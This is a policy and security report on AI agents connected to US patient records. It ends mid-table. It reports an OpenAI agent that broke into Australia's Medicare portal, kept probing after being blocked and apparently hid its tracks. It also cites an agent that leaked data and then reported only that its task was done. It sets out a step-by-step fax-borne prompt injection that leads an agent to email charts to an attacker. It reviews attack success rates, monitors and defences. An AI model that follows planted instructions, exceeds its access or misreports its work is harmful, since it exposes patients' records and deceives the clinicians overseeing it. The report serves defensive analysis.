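# How cybersecurity rules apply to AI agents that use patient records

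## What are these agents, and who regulates their security?

An AI agent is a software system built on a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce language). The agent reads data, acts through other software and takes some steps without a person's approval. Hospitals and clinics in the United States have started to connect agents to patient records. These agents sort incoming letters, draft messages to patients, book appointments and prepare orders for a clinician to sign.

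Those records are protected health information (PHI). The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, uses this term for identifiable health information that a provider, an insurer or one of their contractors holds. An agent that can both read PHI and send email can send PHI to the wrong place, either by mistake or because an outsider has slipped instructions into something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. US law sets detailed cybersecurity requirements for medical devices, but many agents may not count as devices.

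### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers questions. A note-taking tool, or ambient scribe, listens to a visit and drafts a note for the clinician to read and sign. Both produce text, which doesn't affect the patient or the record until someone acts on it. Agents carry out at least some steps without waiting for a person. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of searching for a clinic. An older tool returns a list of contacts, while an agent finds the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot.

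Hospitals used automation long before AI agents. *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, an article for skin specialists, distinguishes agents from older rule-based automation, which runs fixed logic over structured data. A language model can work from a free-text letter whose wording no programmer anticipated. According to the same article, Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology to handle scheduling requests and connect patients to clinical trials.

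Vendors use the word "agent" more loosely than this report does. Xu and colleagues catalogued 29 clinical and research systems as agents, including ambient scribes and systems that phone patients. They found no peer-reviewed evaluation for 20 of the 29. The American Hospital Association (2026), the hospitals' trade body, defines agents more narrowly in its yearly technology questionnaire, as AI that can "build on AI generated content to complete tasks autonomously", and gives a scheduling agent as an example. This report uses that definition, so it does not count a scribe as an agent if every note it writes needs a signature.

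### How an agent reaches the chart

Providers keep patient charts in software called an electronic health record (EHR). According to *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a federally certified EHR in 2024. Other programs exchange data with the EHR through code called an application programming interface (API).

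Many of these interfaces follow a standard called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). FHIR divides a chart into small records called resources, each of a set type. A Patient resource holds the name and birth date, an Observation holds a lab result or a blood pressure, a MedicationRequest holds a prescription, and a DocumentReference points to a document such as a scanned letter. To find a patient's potassium results, a program sends the EHR a web request for Observations with that patient's identifier and the code for potassium, and the EHR returns them in a fixed format. According to *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* in Becker's Hospital Review, 70% of hospitals let patients connect apps to their records through FHIR in 2024.

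A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, controls what each program may request. It grants permissions as scopes, which are short strings such as patient/Observation.rs. In this example, "patient" limits the program to a single patient, "Observation" limits it to Observations, and "rs" lets it read and search but not create, update or delete. Scopes that begin with "user" cover whatever the clinician using the program may see, and those that begin with "system" are for software that runs with no clinician present. The program requests its scopes from an authorisation server, receives a temporary access token and attaches the token to every request. The EHR refuses requests outside those scopes.

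An agent that works through an inbox overnight does so without a user present, so it will generally need system scopes, which can cover every patient in the practice. Scopes control which records in the EHR a program may open or change, but not what happens to a record after the program has opened it. They also do not cover the practice's email account, which is not part of FHIR. An administrator can therefore grant an agent permission to read charts and permission to send mail, each of which looks reasonable alone, and together these allow the agent to send patient records outside the practice.

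Some agents reach patient records by routes other than FHIR. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire has a separate column for EHR vendors' proprietary interfaces and older messaging links. Some of the systems in Xu and colleagues' catalogue use robotic process automation, in which software clicks through another program's screens as a clerk would. In practice, the login such an agent runs under limits what it can do. If the login belongs to a staff member, the EHR will record the agent's actions under that person's name.

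Pennic (2026) reports in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* that agents are working in US health systems without distinct digital identities. Imprivata, which sells a managed login as an alternative, describes a registry of authorised agents, a defined role for each, short-lived tokens instead of stored passwords, and a way for staff to cut off an agent's access in real time.

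The language model inside an agent produces only text, so it cannot open a chart or send an email itself. The developer gives it a written list of tools, such as one that searches charts and one that sends email, and the information each tool needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and details such as the patient's number or the recipient's address. Engineers call this request a tool call. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to write its next request, and the loop continues until the model produces a closing answer instead. The developer's instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and the contents of a stranger's letter all reach the model as text in the same input.

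### The clinic agent

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A primary care practice with 12,000 patients subscribes to an AI agent (the "clinic agent") that a software vendor built on another company's language model. The clinic agent reads patients' charts, their messages from the practice's web portal, and letters faxed by other providers. It drafts replies to patients, emails referrals to specialists, and queues prescription renewals for a clinician to sign. It has its own login, with permission to open any of the 12,000 charts.

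Suppose a cardiologist faxes a letter recommending a higher dose of a blood pressure drug and a course of cardiac rehabilitation. The clinic's agent converts the fax to text, searches for the patient, and opens the medication list and the latest kidney results. It queues a renewal at the new dose, drafts a portal message to explain the change, and emails a referral with a chart summary to a rehabilitation centre. A clinician signs the renewal and a nurse checks the message before it goes out, but nobody checks the email.

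The parts of this example already exist. Xu and colleagues list a product from the EHR company eClinicalWorks that reads incoming faxes and matches lab results to the right chart. Fax is still in use in American medicine, and the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* asked hospitals how often they receive patient information by mail or fax, and separately how often by electronic fax into the EHR. Portal messaging is also widespread, with 92% of hospitals offering patients secure messaging with their providers in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

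A system like this can leak patient information without any attacker. In 2024, a meeting agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario, Canada, through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), which describes the case, also reports that security experts fear an outsider could use planted prompts to take over a physician's agent and look up sensitive information across clinical systems.

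### How many are in use

The most quoted figures on AI agent adoption in health care come from Imprivata, a company with an interest in the findings. It commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy, and published the results in September 2026. Of their organisations, 28% had agents in production, another 44% were piloting them or running proofs of concept, and 21% planned to deploy them within twelve months. Imprivata also reported that 72% of organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval.

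The 72% covers AI tools as well as agents, and Pennic gives the fuller wording as "at least occasionally". A hospital where one department once bought a transcription app without asking would therefore count. The figure is good evidence that IT departments do not have a full list of the AI in their buildings, but weak evidence about agents that read charts. Although 86% of respondents felt confident that they could fully control what agents do, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that only 17% thought existing identity controls were sufficient without adaptation. Imprivata has a commercial interest in doubts about those controls.

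Other surveys found lower adoption. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* reports that 19% of US health care leaders surveyed in the last quarter of 2025 said their organisations had implemented agents, and 51% said they were running proofs of concept. The share among hospitals and clinics may well be smaller, because the respondents included insurers and health technology firms, and the technology firms were furthest ahead. A December 2025 Microsoft study, cited in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), found that only 3% of health system leaders were actively deploying agents, while about 75% were at the stage of pilots and exploration. The two surveys are months apart at most, so the gap between 3% and 19% has more to do with who answered and what counted as an agent than with the pace of adoption.

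No source without a product or service to sell has yet published a national figure for the use of agents. The best neutral survey covers generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or other content. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey, weighted to represent the whole country. The paper, by researchers at the federal health IT office and two universities, reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals used it for ambient note-taking (73%) and to write portal messages (42%). The 2025 questionnaire had no question about agents, but the 2026 version has two, one for agents inside the EHR and one for agents outside it. The 2025 results appeared in October 2026, so a neutral national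 figure for agents may not arrive before late 2027.

There is even less data on doctors' practices, where the clinic agent would work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 19% used AI to draft replies to portal messages and 28% used it to summarise charts. Harrop's *AI use expands leaders shift attention to measurement* (2026) reports an August poll by a medical practice association in which 83% of medical groups used AI in some part of patient visits, though only 189 people answered. The US Census Bureau's business survey, tracked in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, found that only 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in any form in late September and early October 2026. Including social assistance organisations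 probably lowers that figure.

Between a few percent and a quarter of US health systems had probably deployed agents with some freedom to act in 2026, and many more were testing them. AI that drafts messages and summarises charts is already common, and it needs only a few more permissions to become an agent.

### Who protects what

No single US agency answers for the security of a system like the clinic agent. Four of them each protect something different:

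- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects patients from unsafe or ineffective medical devices, and its authority over software, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, extends only to functions that meet the legal definition of a device.
- The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), protects the privacy and security of PHI by enforcing HIPAA against providers, insurers and their contractors.
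- The HHS health IT office, which has used the names ASTP and ONC, looks after the EHR itself, through a programme that certifies health software for functionality, security and interoperability.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, including those of health apps that people use on their own, outside HIPAA.

A single morning's work by the clinic agent can involve all four regulators. The practice's EHR is certified by the health IT office, but an agent that connects to it from outside doesn't need certification. The charts are PHI, so a misdirected referral falls under the Office for Civil Rights. The renewal at a new dose raises the question of whether the agent is a medical device, which the FDA would regulate. If the patient copies the agent's message into a symptom tracker on her own phone, HIPAA no longer covers that copy,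 and the FTC oversees the app.

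## How can text in a patient's file make an agent leak records?

The clinic agent reads text from outside the practice, and anyone with the practice's fax number or a patient portal account can send it. If that text contains instructions meant for the agent, the agent may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a medical journal article, gives the example of a user who asks a poorly secured system for a list of every patient with a particular diagnosis. A clinic has much less control over who sends it faxes and portal messages than over who types into its agent.

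### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a related weakness. Some websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box, so a visitor who typed a piece of a command could make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language that databases use. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as something to look up.

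A language model receives all its input, trusted or not, as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it predicts what should come next. Developers mark where each part of the sequence begins and train the model to give the developers' instructions priority. But the model learns that priority from examples, as a strong tendency, and nothing guarantees that it will always follow it.

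The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned developers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. Its researcher David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between an application's instructions and the untrusted content beside them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the centre's conclusion that developers may never fully remove the weakness and should concentrate on limiting the damage. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for health care agents, also treats prompt injection as a permanent feature of how these models work.

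The problem is harder in medicine because a specialist's letter often contains many legitimate instructions. It may ask the practice to raise a dose, repeat a kidney test in two weeks and send a copy of the results to a rehabilitation centre. The practice bought the agent to act on these requests, so making it ignore every instruction in a letter would defeat that purpose. The model has to identify which requests a colleague would plausibly make, but an attacker can write plausible requests too.

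Injected text can change what an agent does as well as what it writes. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can influence which tool the model picks, which details it fills in, and how it interprets the results of earlier tool calls. The clinic agent, for example, could pick the email tool when the letter required only a renewal, and fill in an address the practice has never written to.

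### What a leak requires

A bad instruction can make an agent leak data only if the agent has certain capabilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The clinic agent has all three because it can read charts, processes incoming letters and can send email.

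This kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing. A scheduling bot on the practice's public website reads strangers' messages but has no access to charts. A tool that summarises charts on a clinician's screen may well read a poisoned letter, and its summary may be wrong as a result, but it can't send the chart to anyone.

The conditions are easier to meet in practice than they sound. Untrusted text can include a patient's own words on an intake form, which can end up in a hospital's discharge summary and sit in the chart for months before an agent opens the summary. Ways for data to get out are also easy to overlook. If an agent can place an image in a message, it can put patient data in the image's web address. When the reader's browser loads the image, it sends that address to whoever runs the server. A reply through the patient portal can also leak records if the patient is the attacker.

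### One attack on the clinic agent

In general terms, an attack by fax would run like this:

1. The attacker writes what looks like an ordinary specialist's letter, adds a passage meant for the software, perhaps in small print at the foot of the second page, and faxes it to the practice.
2. The clinic agent converts the fax to text. Small print and large print come out the same, and the passage joins the developer's instructions in the model's input.
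3. The model starts on the letter and requests the patient's chart. Because the passage has changed what the model predicts should come next, it then requests the charts of other patients.
4. The EHR checks the agent's access token, finds that its permissions cover the whole practice, and returns the records.
5. The model writes a request to the email tool, with the records in the body and an address that the attacker controls. The software around the model sends the message, as it would send a referral.
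6. The agent finishes its real work. It queues the renewal and drafts the portal message, and the clinician and the nurse see nothing odd in either.

The clinic's ordinary safeguards would not raise an alarm. The login system looks for people using accounts they have no right to, but the agent uses its own. Encryption protects a stolen disk or an intercepted message, but the EHR decrypts charts for any authorised program, and the mail server may well encrypt the stolen records on their way to the attacker. A firewall blocks connections the clinic hasn't allowed, and the clinic allows outgoing mail. A virus scanner looks for harmful code, and the fax contains only prose. The EHR's audit log records every chart the agent opened, but the agent opens charts all day, so somebody would have to notice that these charts had nothing to do with the letter.

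An agent that leaks records may not mention it when it reports on its work. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which one attack on a leading model succeeded. The agent sent the data out, then told its user only that the legitimate task was complete. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's summary of what it did.

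### Attacks that change advice

Most medical research on prompt injection measures whether planted text can make a model give dangerous advice, rather than whether it can be used to steal records. Both attacks exploit the same weakness, but the success rate of one can't be used as an estimate for the other.

The best-known figure, a 94.4% success rate for prompt injection, comes from a December 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open, Lee, Jun and colleagues' *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. The researchers simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, running 12 clinical scenarios three times per model with an attack and three times without. The attacks pushed ginseng, opioids or drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, sometimes citing invented research. They succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, and two turns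 later 69.4% of the attacked models' answers still contained the bad advice. The often-quoted total of 216 conversations includes the 108 without an attack, in which the models gave the unsafe recommendation only four times.

Larger models did little better in a follow-up test of one scenario, a pregnant patient with nausea. Injected text led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five of their runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to do so in four of five.

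These numbers apply to a strong attacker, because the researchers' code added the hidden text to the patient's own message before it reached the model. A real attacker would need malicious software in the patient's browser, or control of some other link in between, to do that. The models had no tools or records, so the study measured how easily planted text changes a model's words, but it can't show how often an agent would send out a chart.

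*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) comes closer to the case of the poisoned letter. Its benchmark has 9,697 test cases, of which 1,226 are attacks and the rest are harmless or borderline questions. Some attacks place the instruction in the user's question, and others in a document supplied as reference material, such as a false guideline update. The study tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Without added defences, poisoned documents led to answers of at least moderate harm in 53% to 92% of tests, depending on the model, and to answers of severe harm in 2% to 64%. Attacks in the user's question led to severe harm more often, in 64% to 99% of tests.

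The scoring probably inflates these rates. Another language model graded the answers, and about 27% of its verdicts came back in an unusable format. The researchers counted those as unsafe, which is a cautious choice for a safety test. They also always gave the model the poisoned document to read, so the results don't measure how likely the model was to encounter it otherwise. That matters less for the clinic agent, which reads every fax it receives.

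### Attacks that take data

The closest experiment on the whole attack, in which planted text makes an agent email out private data, used a simulated banking agent. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) gave the agent 16 ordinary customer tasks. They planted text in the data it read along the way, with instructions to email the customer's details to an outsider. Most models complied in around 20% of attempts, and Llama 4 in 40%. Across a larger set of 48 tasks, the average was about 15%. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers assumed an attacker with inside knowledge of the system.

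Two of the study's results are relevant to health records. Requests for a password alone failed on every model but one, while requests that left passwords out succeeded far more often, reaching 93% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had apparently learned to protect certain kinds of secret but disclosed addresses and account balances more readily. The study did not include health information, so it is unclear whether models would protect a medication list. The attacks worked best when the customer's real task already involved extracting data or authorising something, because the theft then resembled the task. A referral is that sort of task, since the clinic agent gathers part of a chart and emails it to another organisation.

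Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a simulated hospital with 22 tools for patients, test results, prescriptions and billing. They used an automated attacker to refine the planted text over many attempts, then ran the finished attacks against eight combinations of model and agent software. In the table, the privacy column covers attempts to make the agent handle personal information its task did not need, and the drug column covers attempts to make it prescribe something needlessly expensive.

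| Agent software and model | All attacks | Privacy attacks | Expensive-drug attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.6% | 0% | 31.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.9% | 10.0% | 51.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 0% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 0% | 89.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 48.2% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 49.1% | 16.7% | 89.7% |
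| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 56.7% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 62.1% | 40.0% | 79.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to refuse obvious privacy violations, while a costly prescription looks like a normal clinical choice. If that is right, the zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because an attacker could disguise a request for records as a normal referral. The researchers tried something similar in a simulated sales department, where they planted a forged email thread implying that the user had already agreed to share some data. The agent treated this as consent, fetched the confidential records and sent them out.

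The hospital results combine several types of attack, some of which require more access than sending a fax. In one published example, the attackers altered the description of a tool that the agent used, which an outsider could do only by compromising the tool's supplier or the hospital's own systems. Across the whole platform, planted tool descriptions worked more often than text planted in documents and messages. The figures therefore probably overstate the danger from letters alone, although email and messaging were among the more vulnerable settings.

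Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested an application that writes hospital reports from the charts of invented patients, using five small, cheap models. The attacker could write in the free-text fields of a chart or in the notes attached to reference X-rays. In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool and all the data. Kearns ran attacks aimed at data or hidden settings 70 times, and patient records leaked in seven. Attacks on the diagnosis succeeded far more often, in 47 of 80 trials. After a redesign that gave each of several agents only the data it needed, no patient records leaked, but 40% of the attacks on the diagnosis still worked. The most persistent ones read like notes from a physician or a radiologist. The numbers are rough because Kearns scored every result alone, ran each attack once per model and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results.

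In that experiment, a leak meant that the records appeared in the report, where someone without permission might read them, not that they left the hospital. None of these health care tests ran the clinic agent's full sequence, in which an outsider's letter leads the agent to email patients' charts.

Agents can also open patient identifiers they don't need when no one has planted a document. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave agents clinical questions that they could answer without knowing who the patient was, along with a tool that returned names and other identifiers. The invented records contained unique marker strings, so the researchers could tell whether an agent had opened the identifiers and whether they appeared in its answer. The 374,000 trials also included tasks that did need identifiers. In the trials that didn't, three of the five models still opened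 them 11% to 38% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so only under the two loosest policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

The most effective pressure was an unsupported claim that someone had approved the access. When a written policy restricted the tool, that claim led the three weaker models to open identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with about 1% or less for a plain request. The claim came from the user, not from a document, so the experiment didn't test indirect injection. But it does show that checking an agent's output can miss this kind of access. Under the strictest policy, the final answer showed no sign of it in about half to nine-tenths of the cases where these models opened the identifiers.

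Any single success rate in this field may be unreliable. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* includes a retest of a small Llama model that had a 62.8% attack success rate in an earlier test. Much of that figure came from faulty scoring and from attack text that never reached the model. After the faults were corrected, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none.

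Low success rates aren't reassuring either, because an attacker can try again. If one fax in ten succeeded, roughly the rate at which records leaked in Kearns's original design, and each attempt were independent, 22 faxes would give about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Real attempts are not independent. Some of Kearns's attacks worked on every model and others on none, so an attacker might succeed with a single page or fail repeatedly, depending on the attack.

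### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest demonstration of such a leak in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. They showed that an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the planted instructions made it put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected, and there is no known theft of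 patient records through EchoLeak.

In Ontario in 2024, the Otter note-taker leaked patient information without any attacker being involved. The product is designed to email a summary to everyone invited, so an out-of-date invitation list was enough to cause the leak. Hostile text is needed only when an outsider wants to choose what leaks and where it goes.

The Australian incident also had no outside attacker, because the agent itself broke in. Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, reports that OpenAI had an agent look up health spending figures for an internal evaluation. On 18 June 2026 the agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, it kept looking for other ways in after meeting access restrictions. It also reportedly wrote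 files to an internal server. Bettelheim cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as saying that the agent appeared to try to hide its tracks.

OpenAI discovered the episode in August while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or personal Medicare information. As of late September, an investigation was continuing with support from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

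None of these three cases is a confirmed theft of patient records by prompt injection. The only real incidents in Bettelheim's October 2026 article on the dangers of agents in hospitals are the Ontario and Australian ones. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. The clinic in the example would discover a theft only by comparing the agent's outgoing mail with the referrals its clinicians had asked for, and until someone did, the clinic would not know it had a breach to report.

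## Which defences work, and how well?

Nobody knows how to build an agent that is immune to prompt injection, so a rule can't usefully require the clinic agent to be. It can instead require defences whose effect has been measured. Developers train models to disregard planted instructions, screen incoming text and watch for signs of an attack, limit what the surrounding software will carry out, and ask a person to approve the agent's actions. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measured the effect of most of these defences, though there is least evidence on human approval.

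### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

A developer can train a model on documents that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. Writing many good examples by hand is hard, so developers have automated the attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The training used self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI uses the attacks to find and repair weaknesses before release.

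Developers publish test results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and in product posts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests browsing agents with an automated attacker that adapts over 100 attempts in each test environment. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without other protection. The company still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

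Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If each browser scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is still consistent with a true success rate of a little over 2%.

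Attack success also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Health care agents that work through the EHR's screens are closer to the graphical interface setting.

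Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The scores accompany OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). At that rate, and again making the doubtful assumption that attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 80 faxes for a 90% chance of at least one success, up from the earlier estimate of 22, but 80 faxes still cost very little.

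Training can also make a model worse at its job. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested medical multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents discuss a case and reach a joint answer. The study added a passage arguing for a wrong answer to each of 591 medical exam questions, in eight styles, and counted how often a system that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's choice. In a system called MDAgents, Meta-SecAlign, a version of the open-weight model Llama trained to resist prompt injection, reduced that share only from 60.9% to 54.7%. Accuracy on questions without any attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%. OpenAI describes the models it hardened with GPT-Red as still highly capable, so such a loss isn't inevitable, but a vendor that builds on a smaller open model can't assume it will avoid this loss.

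### Filters and monitors

A filter checks incoming text before it reaches the model and blocks, removes or flags anything that resembles an attack. The one in Kearns's redesigned hospital report system compared each request with 55 known attack phrases, measured how much it differed from ordinary requests and scored it for suspicious keywords. It rejected two of the 20 attacks planted in chart fields and no legitimate requests. The filter accounted for at most six of the 43 attack trials that worked on the original design but failed on the new one.

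Sakib and colleagues compared several published filters. The table shows their results for MDAgents on two open-weight models. Accuracy is the share of questions the system answered correctly with no attack.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Accuracy, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
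| PromptGuard 2 (flags the record) | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (flags the record) | 18.3% | 89.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (removes suspect text) | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Check of clinical judgments | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

The accuracy columns overstate how useful the two filters that flag whole records are, because a flagged record got no answer. In a clinic, each one would wait for a member of staff. Discussion among the agents didn't filter out the attack. On Llama, the attack succeeded more often against MDAgents than against a single model (60.9% versus 52.2%), because every agent in the discussion read the same planted passage.

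Most filters look for commands, but a planted passage can read like an ordinary clinical opinion. The researchers' own defence, in the last row of the table, checks the record's clinical judgments instead of looking for attacks. A small model sorts the sentences of a record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A larger model then checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If one does, the larger model compares every judgment with the findings alone and deletes those the findings don't support, and the system answers again.

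The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records. When an attacker could revise the passage up to five times, 27% to 35% of attacks got through with the check, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The check also deletes true opinions that the model can't confirm. Adding a correct expert note to each question raised the accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen from 89% to 98%, but with the check on, accuracy was 93%. On the hardest set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but with the check on, it was 52%. Practices ask a cardiologist for an opinion because the answer isn't obvious from the chart, so the check would tend to discard the letters they most need.

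It is also unclear how much this would help against theft, because the researchers measured wrong answers, not theft. Kidney results can support or undermine a change of dose, but they can't show whether an email address is genuine.

A monitor checks the model while it works. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes, into plain language. A second model read the translation, but not the original document, and judged whether someone had manipulated the first. The test used 50 real, de-identified discharge letters and 19 medical images. One attack made the model leave diagnoses out of a summary, and the other made it quietly favour a particular drug.

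For the letters with omitted diagnoses, the monitor caught 49 of 50 cases with one version of the attack and 45 of 50 with another. When the same judge read only the model's answers, it caught 2 of 50 and 1 of 50. The monitor raised one false alarm on 50 letters without an attack, which would mean about two a day for a practice that receives 100 letters daily. It did far worse on one version of the drug attack, flagging 7 of 50 cases even though the model had recommended the drug in all 50. Detection reduces attack success only if something then blocks the flagged output.

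The method needs extra computation for every word the model writes and access to the model's internals. The clinic agent's vendor rents its model from another company and probably couldn't run it, so the vendor would depend on whatever protection the model's developer supplies. That protection can vary widely. In Anthropic's browser product, the first set of safeguards reduced attack success against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports a 57.1% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface after 200 attempts with safeguards on. In June 2026 OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode, which *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes as meant for the small set of users who might need it, arguably including a practice with 12,000 charts.

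### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The ordinary software that carries out the model's requests can refuse a request regardless of what the model has read. This limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an attacker can't weaken it by wording a letter better.

Kearns's redesign is the best-measured example in health care. It divided a single agent's work among several:

- A router decides which agents the report needs and sees no patient data.
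- A search agent fetches the patient's record and passes on only the fields that the other agents need.
- An X-ray agent compares images and has no access to names or other personal details.
- A writing agent produces the report.

A policy file lists the tools each agent may use, and the software blocks everything else. Each agent also starts fresh with every request, because in the original design one user's request could retrieve another patient's report from a shared conversation.

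Kearns ran the same attacks on the original design and the redesign. The attacks' success rate fell from 31% to 10% for text planted in reference material and from 42% to 25% for text planted in chart fields. Attempts to make the agents misuse their tools worked in 7 of 25 trials on the original and in none on the redesign. In six of those seven cases, the model in the redesign still wrote the forbidden request, but the software blocked it.

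Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 result in the report. The writing agent needs permission to write diagnoses, so permission limits did not block these changes. Kearns suggests copying such results directly from the diagnostic software into the report after the model has written its part, but did not test this.

The redesign made the system more useful overall, raising the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. Ordinary reports cost 5% to 20% more and took 7 to 22 seconds longer, and for Covid-19 reports the delay reached 72 seconds with one model. The gains are hard to interpret because Kearns compared a careful design with a careless one and changed many things at once. The filter and the policy file together account for at most 12 of the 43 trials that the redesign fixed, and what fixed the other 31 can't be determined from the logs.

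A stricter design, called CaMeL, fixes the agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Retrieved text can fill in values, such as a date or a dose, but it can't add a step. The software also tracks where each value came from and where it may go. According to Kearns, CaMeL completed most tasks on a standard test with provable security, with some loss of usefulness. It suits an agent whose user asks for something specific, but it works less well for the clinic agent, because the request often arrives in the letter itself.

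Limits like these are also easier to write into a rule than a trained tendency. An inspector can ask which addresses the email tool accepts and then try one that isn't on the list. Applied to the clinic agent, they would look like this:

| Limit | How it would work | What the practice would lose |
|---|---|---|
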